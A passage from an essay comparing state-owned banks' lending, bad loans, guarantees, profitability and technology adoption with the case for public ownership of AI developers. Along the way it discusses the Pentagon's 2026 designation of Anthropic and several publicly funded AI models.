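Computing capacity is the closest match to credit because it is scarce, the developer decides who gets it, and an outsider cannot easily tell a sound allocation from a favour. Release dates matter more for safety. A bank that rushes out loans before an election loses money some years later, and the German defaults suggest how long those losses can take to appear. A developer that shortened its tests for the same reason could release a dangerous model, and the minister who wanted it early might have left office before anyone traced the harm to the missing tests.

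State-owned banks can win voters' goodwill with loans, but they have no counterpart to an AI model's ability to talk to voters directly. Hundreds of millions of people ask AI models about public affairs, so a small change in how a model describes a government could reach far more voters than any lending programme, at almost no cost. The bank studies can show that politicians use the tools they control, but not how large an effect changing a model's answers would have.

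The Sanders bill would limit some of these dangers. Its cap on commissioners from any one party looks useful, because the German lending cycle was strongest where one party dominated the board. But politicians would still choose all seven commissioners. The commissioners' protection from dismissal probably matters more, since the power to punish officials made Pakistan's government banks so easy for politicians to use.

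### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also pressure an AI developer it does not own. In 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a supplier from its contracts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

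Both sides have serious arguments. Anthropic argues that a developer knows the limits of its own model and that some uses are too dangerous to allow for any customer. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker might change or restrict it. The government's supporters can add that elected officials, rather than Anthropic's executives, should decide how the armed forces fight.

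In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one and accepted the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

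The dispute weakens one argument for public ownership and one against it. Opponents cannot claim that private ownership keeps politicians away from AI developers, because the government found a powerful way to punish one for the conditions it set. Supporters often assume that a state with more control would use it to make developers more careful, but here the state wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. This is one case about military use, and the same government might well want stricter limits on what private customers can do with a model.

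Private ownership still allowed Anthropic to refuse in public, keep its policy and take the government to court, and it won one of the two cases. A government that owned a majority of the company could have replaced the executives who refused, without needing a designation or a judge's approval.

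## Bad loans, guarantees and the appetite for risk

A bank can make many bad loans without failing, and who pays for the losses depends on who owns the bank. Ownership can affect the risk that loans go bad, the risk that the bank fails and the risk that the public pays, and it can raise one of these risks while lowering another.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with loans of 100 and capital of 8, loses 10. If the bank is private and the state guarantees deposits, the shareholders lose their 8, the state pays the missing 2, and the bank closes or passes to a new owner. If the state owns the bank, the public loses all 10, and the government usually adds fresh capital so that the bank can carry on. Depositors lose nothing in either case. The public also collects the profits in good years, so state ownership is not always a bad bargain. But it can make a bank safer for depositors while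 exposing taxpayers to larger losses. If the state's backing makes managers less careful, more loans will also go bad.

### Bad loans at state-owned banks

Panizza found that bad loans averaged 9.4% of lending at state-owned commercial banks between 1995 and 2020, against 6.5% at all banks. He counted a bank as state-owned if the government held at least half of it.

| Countries | State-owned banks | All banks |
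|---|---|---|
| All | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Advanced economies | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Middle-income | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Low-income | 14.9% | 10.2% |

Part of the overall gap arises because state-owned banks are more concentrated in middle-income and low-income countries, where banks of every kind have more bad loans. These countries account for three-quarters of Panizza's observations of state-owned banks, compared with just under half of his observations of all banks. If all banks were spread across the three income groups in the way state-owned banks are, their average share of bad loans would be about 7.5%, closing roughly a third of the gap. The rest is a difference between banks in countries at similar income levels. Even in advanced economies, state-owned banks' share of bad loans is almost three percentage points higher. In his 2021 paper, Panizza reported that the gap had narrowed over time in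 advanced and middle-income economies.

These averages cannot show that state-owned banks take too much risk, because governments may tell them to serve customers whom private banks refuse. Evidence on how lenders and managers respond to state backing is more useful.

### Two ratings for the same bank

In the 2000s large European banks had two kinds of credit rating. An issuer rating measured how likely a bank was to default, counting any outside help it could expect. An individual rating measured its strength without that help. Giuliano Iannotta, Giacomo Nocera and Andrea Sironi compared the two for 210 large banks in 16 countries between 2000 and 2009.

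Government-owned banks had worse individual ratings than private banks but better issuer ratings, according to *Why Should European Governments Privatize Public Banks*, Bocconi University's summary of a study. Although riskier as businesses, they were safer borrowers and could raise money more cheaply. Their accounts supported the worse individual ratings, showing less capital, lower profits and more money set aside for losses relative to their loans. The results were stronger for the crisis years of 2007 to 2009 and for German banks.

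The banks' own risk and the outside support they could expect rose in election years and the two years after, which fits the lending cycles that Dinc and others found. Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi concluded that ending formal guarantees would not be enough and that governments should sell their banks quickly. Germany has partly tested the first conclusion by ending the guarantees while keeping ownership.

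### Germany ends a guarantee

Until 2001, public guarantees covered the debts of Germany's savings banks, which their local governments own. Private banks complained that this was an unfair advantage, and after a lawsuit the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. Debts that the savings banks took on after July 2005 had no guarantee, and debts from the four years before that kept it only if they fell due by the end of 2015. Governments usually change bank guarantees during a crisis, when much else is changing, but here a legal dispute set the timing. Local governments still owned the banks afterward, so researchers could study the guarantee separately from state ownership.

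Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, matched all the savings banks with their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. They measured each borrower's safety by its Z-score, an estimate, based on its accounts, of how far it is from bankruptcy. After the guarantee ended, the average borrower's score rose by 7.5% and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The savings banks had dropped their riskiest customers and set stricter standards for new ones. The customers who remained were safer but paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, so the guarantee had probably been subsidising borrowers as well as banks.

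The change was larger at savings banks that had been riskier beforehand, and so had gained most from the guarantee. It did not appear at a comparison group of German banks that had never had a guarantee, whose borrowers tended to become riskier during the recession of 2002 and 2003. Investors also demanded more interest on savings banks' bonds as soon as the decision was announced, but not on the comparison group's bonds.

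A guarantee can also make a bank more cautious, because cheap funding raises its future profits, which its owners lose if it fails. In the earlier example, owners with 2 of capital could take a losing bet that would gain 10 or lose 12 with equal odds. Suppose the bank's future profits are worth F if it survives. If the owners refuse the bet, they have 2 + F. If they take it, they have an even chance of 12 + F and otherwise nothing, which is worth 6 + F/2 on average. Betting is better for them only if F is below 8. A guarantee that raised F from 5 to 10 would therefore stop them from gambling, and they would gamble again if it were removed.

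*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* argues that something like this happened in Germany. It attributes the savings banks' higher funding costs to the Landesbanken, the regional state banks linked to them, which had also lost their guarantees and passed their own higher costs on through the network. On this account, lenders were not watching the savings banks any more closely than before, and the savings banks took more risk because they expected lower future profits.

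Both studies find that funding became more expensive, but they differ on why and on what the banks did next. Gropp and colleagues have the more direct evidence on lending, because they could see which borrowers lost credit and compare the savings banks with other banks in the same economy. But a bank can take risks in other ways, so safer borrowers do not prove that the banks were safer overall.

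The savings banks' lending still followed county elections between 2006 and 2016, after the guarantee had ended. Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi were therefore partly right. The guarantee seems to have encouraged careless lending, and removing it seems to have helped, but political lending came from public ownership and so continued.

### A flight to state-owned banks

Throughout the global financial crisis, Indian law required the government to meet the obligations of state-owned banks if they failed. Deposit insurance at private banks covered only 100,000 rupees, about $2,000, and paid out slowly.

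Acharya, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Deposit and Credit Reallocation in a Banking Panic*, used central bank records to follow deposits branch by branch. In the year to March 2009, about 0.7% of branches suffered a run. At a typical branch that did, deposits fell by 25%, after growing by 25% the year before. The money went to state-owned branches in the same areas, while other private branches there gained nothing.

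The private banks that had lost deposits then lent less, and their share of bad loans fell. The state-owned banks that had gained deposits lent more, and their bad loans rose about three years later. Firms that borrowed from these state-owned banks received more credit but were more likely to earn too little to cover their interest. Bad loans were reported late partly because the Reserve Bank gave banks some latitude over when to recognise them.

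Acharya and colleagues identified the weakest state-owned banks as those whose shares had fallen most on the stock market's worst days in 2007. Compared with other state-owned banks, these banks offered higher interest to attract deposits, expanded their lending more and had more of those loans go bad. Without the state's promise, depositors would have had good reason to avoid them. The central government eventually restrained the competition for deposits.

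Depositors may have run from branches that were already in trouble, so Acharya and colleagues used the fact that a private branch was more likely to suffer a run if a state-owned branch stood in the same postal district. They found similar results using the 2005 branch-licensing rule that Young had studied. They estimate that the runs lowered productivity by 17%, which seems too much for trouble at so few branches, and the estimate depends on a model of the whole economy. The evidence that loans got worse at the receiving banks is stronger. But the state-owned banks also gave frightened savers somewhere to move their money, some of which might otherwise have left the banking system.

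### India's lending boom and the 2015 review

Many of the loans behind India's later bad-loan crisis dated from 2006 to 2008. Raghuram Rajan, who governed the Reserve Bank from 2013 to 2016, described their history in a note to a parliamentary committee that The Wire published in 2018. The economy was growing quickly, and companies had finished earlier power plants and other projects on time and within budget. Banks expected this to continue, so they let companies borrow more and put in less of their own money. Some banks relied on project reports from the borrower's own investment bank. One businessman told Rajan that banks had pursued him with chequebooks and asked him how much he wanted.

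Growth then slowed. Scandals over the allocation of coal mines made officials afraid to approve projects, so projects stalled and their costs rose. Companies with little of their own money left in a project had little reason to rescue it. Banks often lent struggling borrowers more money to repay old loans, a practice called evergreening, which hid the losses and made them larger.

Private banks also lent in the boom, but Rajan wrote that state-owned banks kept financing these businessmen while private banks were getting out. He thought state-owned banks had monitored their borrowers badly, and he complained that too many loans went to well-connected businessmen with a history of default. He declined to call corruption a major cause because it was hard to distinguish from overconfidence and incompetence. His account fits the agency view at least as well as the political one.

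Indian courts were also very slow to make borrowers pay. In 2013–14 the special debt tribunals recovered only 13% of the money at stake. But private banks relied on the same courts, so this cannot explain why state-owned banks did worse.

In 2015 the Reserve Bank of India began its asset quality review, sending inspectors to apply the same rules to every troubled loan. Until then, one bank might report a borrower as sound while another reported the same borrower as bad. At state-owned banks, recorded bad loans rose from 2.27 trillion rupees in March 2014 to 5.4 trillion two years later. Some officials and bankers accused the Reserve Bank of creating the problem, and of slowing the economy by forcing banks to admit it. Raghuram Rajan, its governor, replied that state-owned banks' lending had begun to fall behind that of the new private banks in early 2014, before the review, and that it fell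 mainly in the sectors where their loans had gone bad.

Bad loans at India's state-owned banks peaked in the year to March 2018 at nearly 15% of their lending, as Business Standard's *Bad loans at a decade low, but stress in agriculture sector persists* (2026) reported. The share at private banks stayed far lower. State-owned banks held about 85% of India's bad loans, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Examining the rise of non performing assets in India*, but made only a little over 70% of the loans.

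The finance ministry later argued in the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2020-21* (2021) that the review had missed a great deal. It pointed out that the extra money banks set aside for losses doubled in 2017–18, a year after the review should have been complete. Both sides had a reputation to protect, since Rajan had launched the review and the ministry was responsible for the banks.

### Who paid for the bad loans

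When the review began, the government planned to put about 0.7 trillion rupees of new capital into its banks over four years. By March 2019 it had put in 2.5 trillion. A minister told parliament that the total for the five years to March 2021 was 3.11 trillion rupees (Rediff, *PSBs recapitalised with Rs 3.10 lakh cr over 5 years*, 2022). That was more than $40 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

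Nearly nine-tenths of this money came through recapitalisation bonds. The government sold bonds to the banks, which paid with money they already held. It then used the proceeds to buy new shares in the same banks. The banks' capital rose at once, but taxpayers paid the interest over many years, so a voter looking at the annual budget would have seen only a small part of the cost.

The money also came with few effective conditions. In 2012 the finance ministry signed agreements that made future capital depend on each bank's performance. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Recapitalisation of Public Sector Banks* (2017) found that the ministry did not follow them. The banks owed the ministry 273 progress reports and delivered 21. In 2015–16 and 2016–17 the ministry reserved part of the new capital for banks that met their targets, but released the money even though most banks missed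 them. The banks therefore faced a soft budget constraint. The ministry had strong reasons to pay, because refusing would have hurt depositors and borrowers as well as managers.

Private investors could have shared the cost. The government wanted its banks to raise 1.1 trillion rupees from the markets by 2018–19, but they had raised only 77 billion by March 2017. It also insisted on keeping at least 52% of each bank, which limited how many shares a bank could sell to others.

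In his 2017 speech *The Unfinished Agenda*, Viral Acharya, then a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, warned that undercapitalised banks had capital "only to survive, not to grow", and blamed them for much of India's economic slowdown. He compared India's delay in dealing with the problem to Japan's in the 1990s, when private banks propped up failing firms and the government took almost a decade to recapitalise the banks properly. The Japanese case shows that private owners can hide losses as well.

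### The recovery

By March 2026 bad loans at India's state-owned banks had fallen to 1.9% of lending, the lowest on record, according to IANS's *Gross NPAs of public sector banks fall to historic low* (2026). The share for all Indian banks was 1.8%, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Financial Institutions* (2026). State-owned banks still have a slightly higher share of bad loans overall than private banks, but private banks have had the higher share of bad personal loans since 2024–25.

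The bad-loan ratio makes all the banks' lending look better than it was. Business Standard noted that they had written off close to 16.35 trillion rupees, and a written-off loan leaves the ratio even if the borrower never pays. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans, 15 of them bad, and writes off 10 of the bad ones. Its share of bad loans falls to 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, though nobody has repaid anything. If it then doubles its lending and none of the new loans go bad, the share falls to 2.8%. Lending by India's state-owned banks did nearly double, from 67.7 trillion rupees in March 2021 to 127 trillion in September 2026.

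New bad loans are a better guide, because write-offs do not affect them. At state-owned banks they fell from 2.35% of lending in 2021–22 to an annual rate of 0.62% in the six months to September 2026, according to finance ministry figures reported in IANS's *Net NPA ratio of public sector banks falls to an all-time low* (2026). This real improvement followed the fresh capital, closer tracking of troubled loans and a 2016 bankruptcy law that let lenders take companies away from owners who defaulted. Most of these changes also applied to private banks.

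Two well-informed critics, Rajan and Acharya, had expected much worse. In 2020, after both had left the Reserve Bank, they called the reform of state-owned banks "still-born" and warned that pandemic losses might be more than the government could pay, according to ThePrint's *Modi govt's reform of public banks a still-born effort*. They wanted the government to cut its stakes below 50% and sell some banks outright. The banks recovered with the government still in control. They have since earned nearly 8 trillion rupees in five and a half years, according to Free Press Journal's *PSU Banks Earn Nearly ₹8 Lakh Crore In 5.5 Years*, more than twice what the government put in between 2016 and 2021.

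State ownership evidently does not make bad lending permanent. But a low share of bad loans during a boom is weak evidence of careful lending, because loans take years to go bad. In 2008, near the height of the last boom, only 2.3% of Indian bank loans were bad. The Reserve Bank of India has estimated that if the share at the main banks jumped to 8.1%, they would have enough capital as a group, but state-owned banks would lose more of theirs than private banks would.

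### When a private bank fails

Yes Bank, a fast-growing private lender, had reached a similar position by the end of 2019, with almost a fifth of its loans bad. In March 2020 the Reserve Bank took control of it and limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees per depositor. The State Bank of India and several private banks put in 100 billion rupees, and the limit ended within two weeks. Existing shareholders kept only a small part of the company. The administrator cancelled about 84 billion rupees of the bank's riskiest bonds, and the bondholders challenged the cancellation in court.

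IDBI Bank, which the government then controlled, was even worse off in March 2018, when about 28% of its loans were bad. Its depositors never faced a limit on withdrawals. The state-owned Life Insurance Corporation bought a majority of the bank in January 2019, so both the losses and control stayed largely in the public sector.

Because Yes Bank was privately owned, its investors bore much of the loss, which gives other banks' investors a reason to ask questions earlier. The public was still involved, because the largest rescuer was the state-owned State Bank of India, which in 2025 sold part of its stake for more than twice what it had paid per share. Customers also lost access to their savings for a fortnight, which state ownership would probably have prevented.

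### Steadier lending in downturns

The strongest argument for accepting some of these losses is that state-owned banks can keep lending in a recession when private banks stop. In developing and emerging economies, lending by state-owned banks rises and falls less with the economy than lending by private banks does. Panizza listed nine later studies that broadly agreed with his 2006 finding with Micco, and he found the same pattern before and after the global financial crisis. Steadier lending seems to help borrowers, since industries that employ many workers relative to their machinery do better in recessions in countries where the state owns more of the banks. So do industries with many small firms, although that result was reliable only in advanced economies. The steadier lending did not make state-owned banks less profitable over the cycle, but it did affect when their bad loans appeared.

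His 2024 paper adds that state-owned banks steady credit more after good economic news than after bad. On average, they seem to do more to restrain booms than to support lending in recessions, which would suggest a smaller appetite for risk when other banks are lending too freely. India's state-owned banks did not show this restraint between 2006 and 2008. They also stopped being a steady source of credit once their losses mounted, because the government was slow to replace the capital, so the steadying effect appears to depend on prompt recapitalisation.

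Banks that lend steadily can also lend badly. The extra credit in India after the runs of 2008 and 2009 went to firms that later did worse. A government that wants its banks to lend through a recession has to accept more defaults, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which defaults came from useful lending and which from carelessness.

### Public backing for AI developers

AI developers have already asked for public help with their financing. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of the equipment that data centres need. The following month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's computing, but she soon backed away from the remark. Altman wrote that OpenAI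 neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Sacks, then advising Trump, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed.

The US government has also helped indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. The loan helps supply power to a company that develops AI, but it doesn't cover that company's losses. If Kimball's objection to the Sanders fund is right, a public stake in OpenAI might reassure lenders more than a loan like this does, even without a signed guarantee.

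An owner that covers losses would remove the threat of failure, which discourages an AI developer from taking risks, and would also remove the need to race for revenue. The bank evidence is mainly about the threat of failure, and it implies that a publicly backed developer would take more risks than one whose lenders and investors could lose their money. The evidence on racing is much thinner. A developer with secure funding could delay a release, as a bank with valuable future profits can turn down a risky loan, but studies of the German guarantees disagree about whether banks behave that way. India's weakest state-owned banks were in no danger of closing in 2008, yet they competed for deposits harder than any other banks.

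## Profitability, costs and the adoption of new technology

A bank's profit depends on its running costs, the interest it pays depositors and how many of its loans go bad. Researchers usually measure it by return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the bank's total assets, mainly loans. Many sound banks earn only about 1%. Small differences matter because banks have little capital relative to their assets. At a bank with capital equal to 8% of assets, an extra half-point of return on assets adds about six points to the owners' annual return.

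### Are state-owned banks less profitable?

*Bank ownership and performance. Does politics matter?* (Micco, Panizza and Yañez, 2007) compares state-owned and private banks in the same country and year between 1995 and 2002, allowing for their size and type of business. In developing countries, state-owned banks had a return on assets 0.9 percentage points lower than private domestic banks, a large gap given the average of 1.7%. In rich countries there was no reliable difference.

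Panizza later studied the question again twice with more years of data and got two different answers. The table shows the gap in return on assets between state-owned and private banks, in percentage points where the papers give a figure.

| Study | Years | Developing countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micco and colleagues | 1995–2002 | −0.91 | −0.05* |
| Panizza, 2021 paper | 1995–2009 | Lower | No reliable gap |
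| Panizza, 2021 paper | 2010–2018 | No reliable gap | Lower |
| Panizza, 2024 paper | 1995–2009 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Panizza, 2024 paper | 2010–2020 | −0.39 | −0.18* |

*Could be due to chance.

The two Panizza papers cover nearly the same years, so their disagreement about developing countries after 2010 probably comes from the choice of controls. Panizza held operating costs, such as wages and rent, constant in the 2021 paper but not in the 2024 paper.

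Suppose a private bank and a state-owned bank each have assets of 100 and earn 4 after paying interest and covering bad loans. The private bank spends 2.5 on staff and offices and makes a profit of 1.5. The state-owned bank employs more people, spends 3 and makes 1. The gap in profit is 0.5. A regression that holds operating costs constant compares the state-owned bank with a private bank that also spends 3, and finds no gap. Both results are correct, but the second leaves out the effect of overstaffing, one of critics' main complaints about state-owned banks.

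Panizza's other results partly support this explanation. In 2024, Panizza found that state-owned banks had higher staff costs than similar private banks in developing countries but not in rich ones. Holding costs constant should therefore hide a profitability gap in developing countries but not in rich ones, as happened after 2010. This explanation doesn't fit the earlier period, when the 2021 paper found a gap in developing countries even with costs held constant. The size of the gap also depends on how banks are weighted. Micco and colleagues weighted each bank by its share of its country's banking assets, so their estimate mostly describes the largest banks.

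### Where the money goes

Panizza's 2024 paper tested three possible reasons for low profits at state-owned banks: more bad loans, smaller margins between interest earned and interest paid, and higher costs. The evidence was strongest for bad loans. The share of bad loans was 3.5 percentage points higher at state-owned banks than at similar private banks before 2010, and 1.9 points higher afterwards. But the profit gap hardly narrowed, so bad loans cannot fully explain it.

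Staff numbers account for much of the rest in developing countries. State-owned banks there spent about 5.6 percentage points more of their income on staff than private banks of similar size, because they had more employees, not better-paid ones. Micco and colleagues had found the same for the 1990s, when state-owned banks in developing countries employed about 20% more people relative to their assets. In the raw figures, wages took a smaller share of income at state-owned banks than at all banks (18.6% compared with 20.1%), but state-owned banks have on average over double the assets of banks in general, and large banks need fewer staff for each unit of business.

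State-owned banks' margins were no smaller. They paid less for their funds than private domestic banks did, possibly because of the state's backing, and passed only part of the saving on to borrowers. Their reported profits therefore probably include a hidden subsidy, without which the profit gap would be wider.

### India's staffing figures have reversed

Overstaffing was long the standard complaint about India's state-owned banks. In March 2002 the nationalised banks held 11.7 million rupees of deposits per employee, while private banks held 20.5 million, according to Banerjee and colleagues. The order has since reversed, with about 187 million rupees per employee at state-owned banks and 101 million at private ones. These figures are each group's deposits, from the Reserve Bank of India's *Commercial Banks* (2025), divided by its staff in March 2025, which was 757,641 at state-owned banks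 and 838,150 at private banks according to Rediff's *PSBs' staff count rises for 1st time in 5 years* (2025).

Slow hiring explains part of the change. The number of staff at state-owned banks rose in 2024–25 for the first time in five years, and by only 0.2%. *PSU banks gain productivity edge, outpace private peers* (Ghosh and Sengupta, 2026) also reported that industry observers credited a better working culture and government pressure. The median profit per employee was 1.96 million rupees at state-owned banks and 1.45 million at private ones. This exaggerates the state-owned banks' lead, because a median counts small private banks as heavily as large ones. Dividing each group's total profit by its total staff gives 2.35 million rupees at state-owned banks and 2.26 million at private ones.

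A separate study in the Reserve Bank's bulletin, *Labour Cost Efficiency of Indian Banks* (2019), found that state-owned banks used their wage spending more efficiently than private banks between 2005 and 2018. They still spend about twice as much on wages per employee as private banks, so comparing staff numbers alone understates their relative labour costs.

Private banks nevertheless earn much more on their assets. The Reserve Bank's accounts for 2024–25 show where the difference comes from. The figures in the table are percentages of average assets.

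| | State-owned banks | Private banks |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned minus interest paid | 2.63 | 3.63 |
| Fees and other income | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| Operating costs | −1.86 | −2.37 |
| Provisions, mainly for bad loans and tax | −0.76 | −1.01 |
| Net profit | 1.09 | 1.71 |

Relative to their assets, India's state-owned banks now have lower operating costs than private banks, the reverse of the usual pattern in developing countries. They earn less because they charge borrowers less. Their loans yielded 8.5%, compared with 10.0% at private banks, although both paid about 5% on deposits. Some of the extra interest at private banks compensates for riskier lending, and some is probably profit that a state-owned bank gives up. State-owned banks' return on assets has barely changed since, at 1.11% in the half-year to September 2026, according to IANS's *Public sector banks earn Rs 8 lakh crore net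 profit* (2026).

### When low profit is a choice

Low profit fits all three theories of state ownership, as Sapienza pointed out, so it does not prove that a bank has failed. If a state-owned bank earns less than a private bank because it lends more cheaply to small farmers, the farmers gain what the bank gives up and the country loses nothing. The money is wasted, however, if the bank earns less because its staff have too little to do.

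State-owned banks may also create benefits that appear in other firms' accounts. In their reappraisal of public banking, Levy Yeyati, Micco and Panizza reported tentative evidence that public banks make private banks more efficient. High profits can also be misleading, since a bank with cheap state-backed funds should be very profitable.

Social aims do not explain all of the gap, however, because it widens in election years. In developing countries, the return on assets of state-owned banks was about 0.9 percentage points lower than that of private banks in a typical non-election year and about 1.5 points lower in an election year. Micco and colleagues found that costs did not rise in election years. Margins fell and lending grew, so the state-owned banks were apparently lending more on easier terms.

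This also answers an objection to Dinc's finding that state-owned banks lend more before elections, which is that firms may want to borrow more in those years, perhaps because the government is spending more. Extra demand would let a bank charge more, so its margin should rise. In rich countries, too, the margins of state-owned banks fell sharply in election years, from about the same as private banks' to 0.25 points below, though their profits did not measurably change.

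### Credit checks at Indian banks

Profit figures are a poor guide to how a firm responds to new technology. India provides an unusually clean test of that response. A law that took effect in December 2007 required lenders to report loans and repayments to credit bureaus, companies that compile borrowers' records and assign credit scores. Banks did not have to consult the records before lending, but a report cost only 15 to 30 US cents.

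Mishra, Prabhala and Rajan (2019), in *The Relationship Dilemma*, studied which Indian banks checked borrowers' credit bureau records before lending. They took a random 1% of the borrowers recorded by India's oldest credit bureau and looked for a check in the 180 days before each loan. They compared state-owned banks with "new private banks", which were licensed after India opened up its economy in 1991.

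In 2015, eight years after the law took effect, state-owned banks checked the borrower's record before making 12% of their loans, while new private banks did so for 67%. State-owned banks make many loans backed by gold and many under the priority-sector rules, and a score is less useful for both kinds. Excluding those loans, the figures were 44% and 88%.

The remaining gap came almost entirely from existing customers. State-owned banks checked at least 95% of new customers in every year, much like the private banks, so they evidently knew how to use the system. But they ran checks before only 23% of their loans to previous borrowers, compared with 72% at new private banks. Many of the unchecked customers had a credit score.

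A bank should make better lending decisions about customers it already knows. At new private banks, 0.45% of checked loans to existing customers with credit scores fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 0.93% for new customers. At state-owned banks the pattern was reversed, at 0.58% for existing customers and 0.44% for new ones. Mishra and colleagues estimated that state-owned banks could have cut late payment on their unchecked loans from about 1.3% to 0.57% if they had copied the new private banks' checks, lending decisions and loan management. Checking alone would have achieved less. The researchers could not tell how much of the benefit came from the information in credit reports and how much from the extra care taken by loan officers who request them.

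When a credit report showed a score for an existing customer, state-owned banks approved 22% of applications, compared with 33% at new private banks. When the report had no score, state-owned banks approved 59%, compared with 22% at the private banks. One possible explanation is that a poor score leaves written evidence that an auditor could later use against a loan officer who ignored it. This may also have given officers a reason not to request reports.

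### Old habits or state ownership?

This seems to fit the agency view, in which managers have little reason to improve. Mishra and colleagues tested that explanation by adding a third group, the 14 "old private banks" that the government had left private in 1969 and 1980 because they were small. Their median age was 89 years, compared with 87 for the state-owned banks. The old private banks were no faster, and over the whole period they checked about 14% of applications from existing customers, compared with 20% at state-owned banks.

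Mishra and colleagues therefore blame inherited practices. The branch rules of the 1970s pushed both groups into villages where few people had written records, so head offices had to let loan officers use their own judgement. The officers later resisted giving up that freedom. Two patterns fit this account. Banks that did more of their business outside cities checked existing customers less often, even when the customer lived in a city. State-owned and old private banks were also least likely to check the customers they had known longest.

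The old private banks were slow without a state owner, but ownership may still have mattered. The slow private banks stayed small, while state-owned banks still supplied 71% of the country's credit in 2015. Customers could move to the new private banks, but the government kept its own banks open and supplied them with capital. State ownership may therefore do more to keep slow firms large than to make them slow.

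### Innovation by the banks' customers

A state-owned bank might also affect technology through the firms it lends to. The evidence on this is thinner, and it does not show that state ownership itself helps or harms innovation. Panizza (2021) used World Bank surveys of more than 134,000 firms in 140 countries. In low-income countries, especially in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, firms that innovated were more likely to have borrowed from a state-owned bank, and so were firms that reported trouble getting finance, as the development view predicts. But state-owned firms and members of large conglomerates were also more likely to borrow from state-owned banks, and those firms can usually find money elsewhere.

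The surveys cannot show whether the loans caused the innovation or whether state-owned banks attracted innovative customers. Studies with stronger evidence on cause have found mixed results. Access to the State Bank helped Russian factories to mechanise, but extra farm credit in Indian villages with nationalised banks had no measurable effect on irrigation.

### A public success in payments

The best example of successful public innovation in Indian finance is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money instantly by phone between accounts at different banks. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company, launched it in 2016. The Reserve Bank and the banks' trade association set up the company in 2008, and state-owned and private banks own its shares. By August 2025 UPI was carrying 20 billion payments a month.

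UPI came about because the central bank pushed rival banks to share one system, which none of them had much reason to build alone, so it is not the product of a state-owned bank. Private companies then competed to make the apps, and two of these, Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe, handle more than four-fifths of the payments. Shops have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments since 2020, which helped the system spread but left banks dependent on government subsidies for part of the cost.

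Instant bank transfers already existed in India and elsewhere when UPI began. The achievement was to connect hundreds of banks through one simple system and persuade hundreds of millions of people to use it. Credit scoring, too, had long been routine in the United States. Both ideas had already been shown to work, and the difficulty for India was getting organisations to adopt them.

Advancing the frontier is harder than adopting existing technology. Nobody knows in advance which research project will succeed, so a developer has to attract scarce people, pay for many failures and stop hopeless projects early. A soft budget constraint makes stopping them harder. But secure funding can also support research that will not make money for decades, and governments have used it to build nuclear weapons and land people on the Moon. The bank studies cover only adoption, so they offer little guidance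 on whether a state-owned developer could build the most capable AI models.

### What publicly funded AI developers have built

Switzerland has the clearest example of a public AI model. In September 2025 its two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from more than 1,000 languages. Unlike leading private developers, they published the model, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data.

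A rough rule gives the computing involved. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so Apertus needed about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is below the 10²⁵ at which the Sanders bill would begin to tax a model's developer. It is also about a third of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier and which used about 2 × 10²⁵ by those estimates.

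India's AI programme is closer to procurement than to public ownership, because the government has mainly paid private firms. In March 2024 it approved an AI mission with a five-year budget of 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) to subsidise computing, data and start-ups. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam, a private start-up, to build a national model on subsidised chips. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

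The Gulf states have spent more freely. In September 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest models anyone could download. The institute's 2024 and 2025 models were much smaller. The emirate's AI university built its K2 Think model on one from Alibaba, a private Chinese company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which offers an Arabic model with 34 billion parameters. Abu Dhabi has also bought shares in leading private developers, including OpenAI through its investment company MGX.

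None of these public efforts came close to the leading models of 2026, which private American companies built. This is weak evidence against public ownership, because no democratic government has spent as much on its own model as those companies spend. India's programme costs about $250 million a year, while OpenAI expected to lose an average of more than $6 billion a year between 2023 and 2029. Most private developers also lag far behind the leaders. The Swiss developers of Apertus had other aims too, including openness and respect for website owners who did not want their text used. Apertus did well by those standards, much as a state-owned bank can succeed at something other than profit.

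### Is a slow developer a safe one?

Slow adoption of a useful tool is a disadvantage in banking but might be a benefit in AI, where the main fear is that developers will release powerful systems before anyone understands them. Similarly, in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, a public manager's weak incentive to cut costs protects quality.

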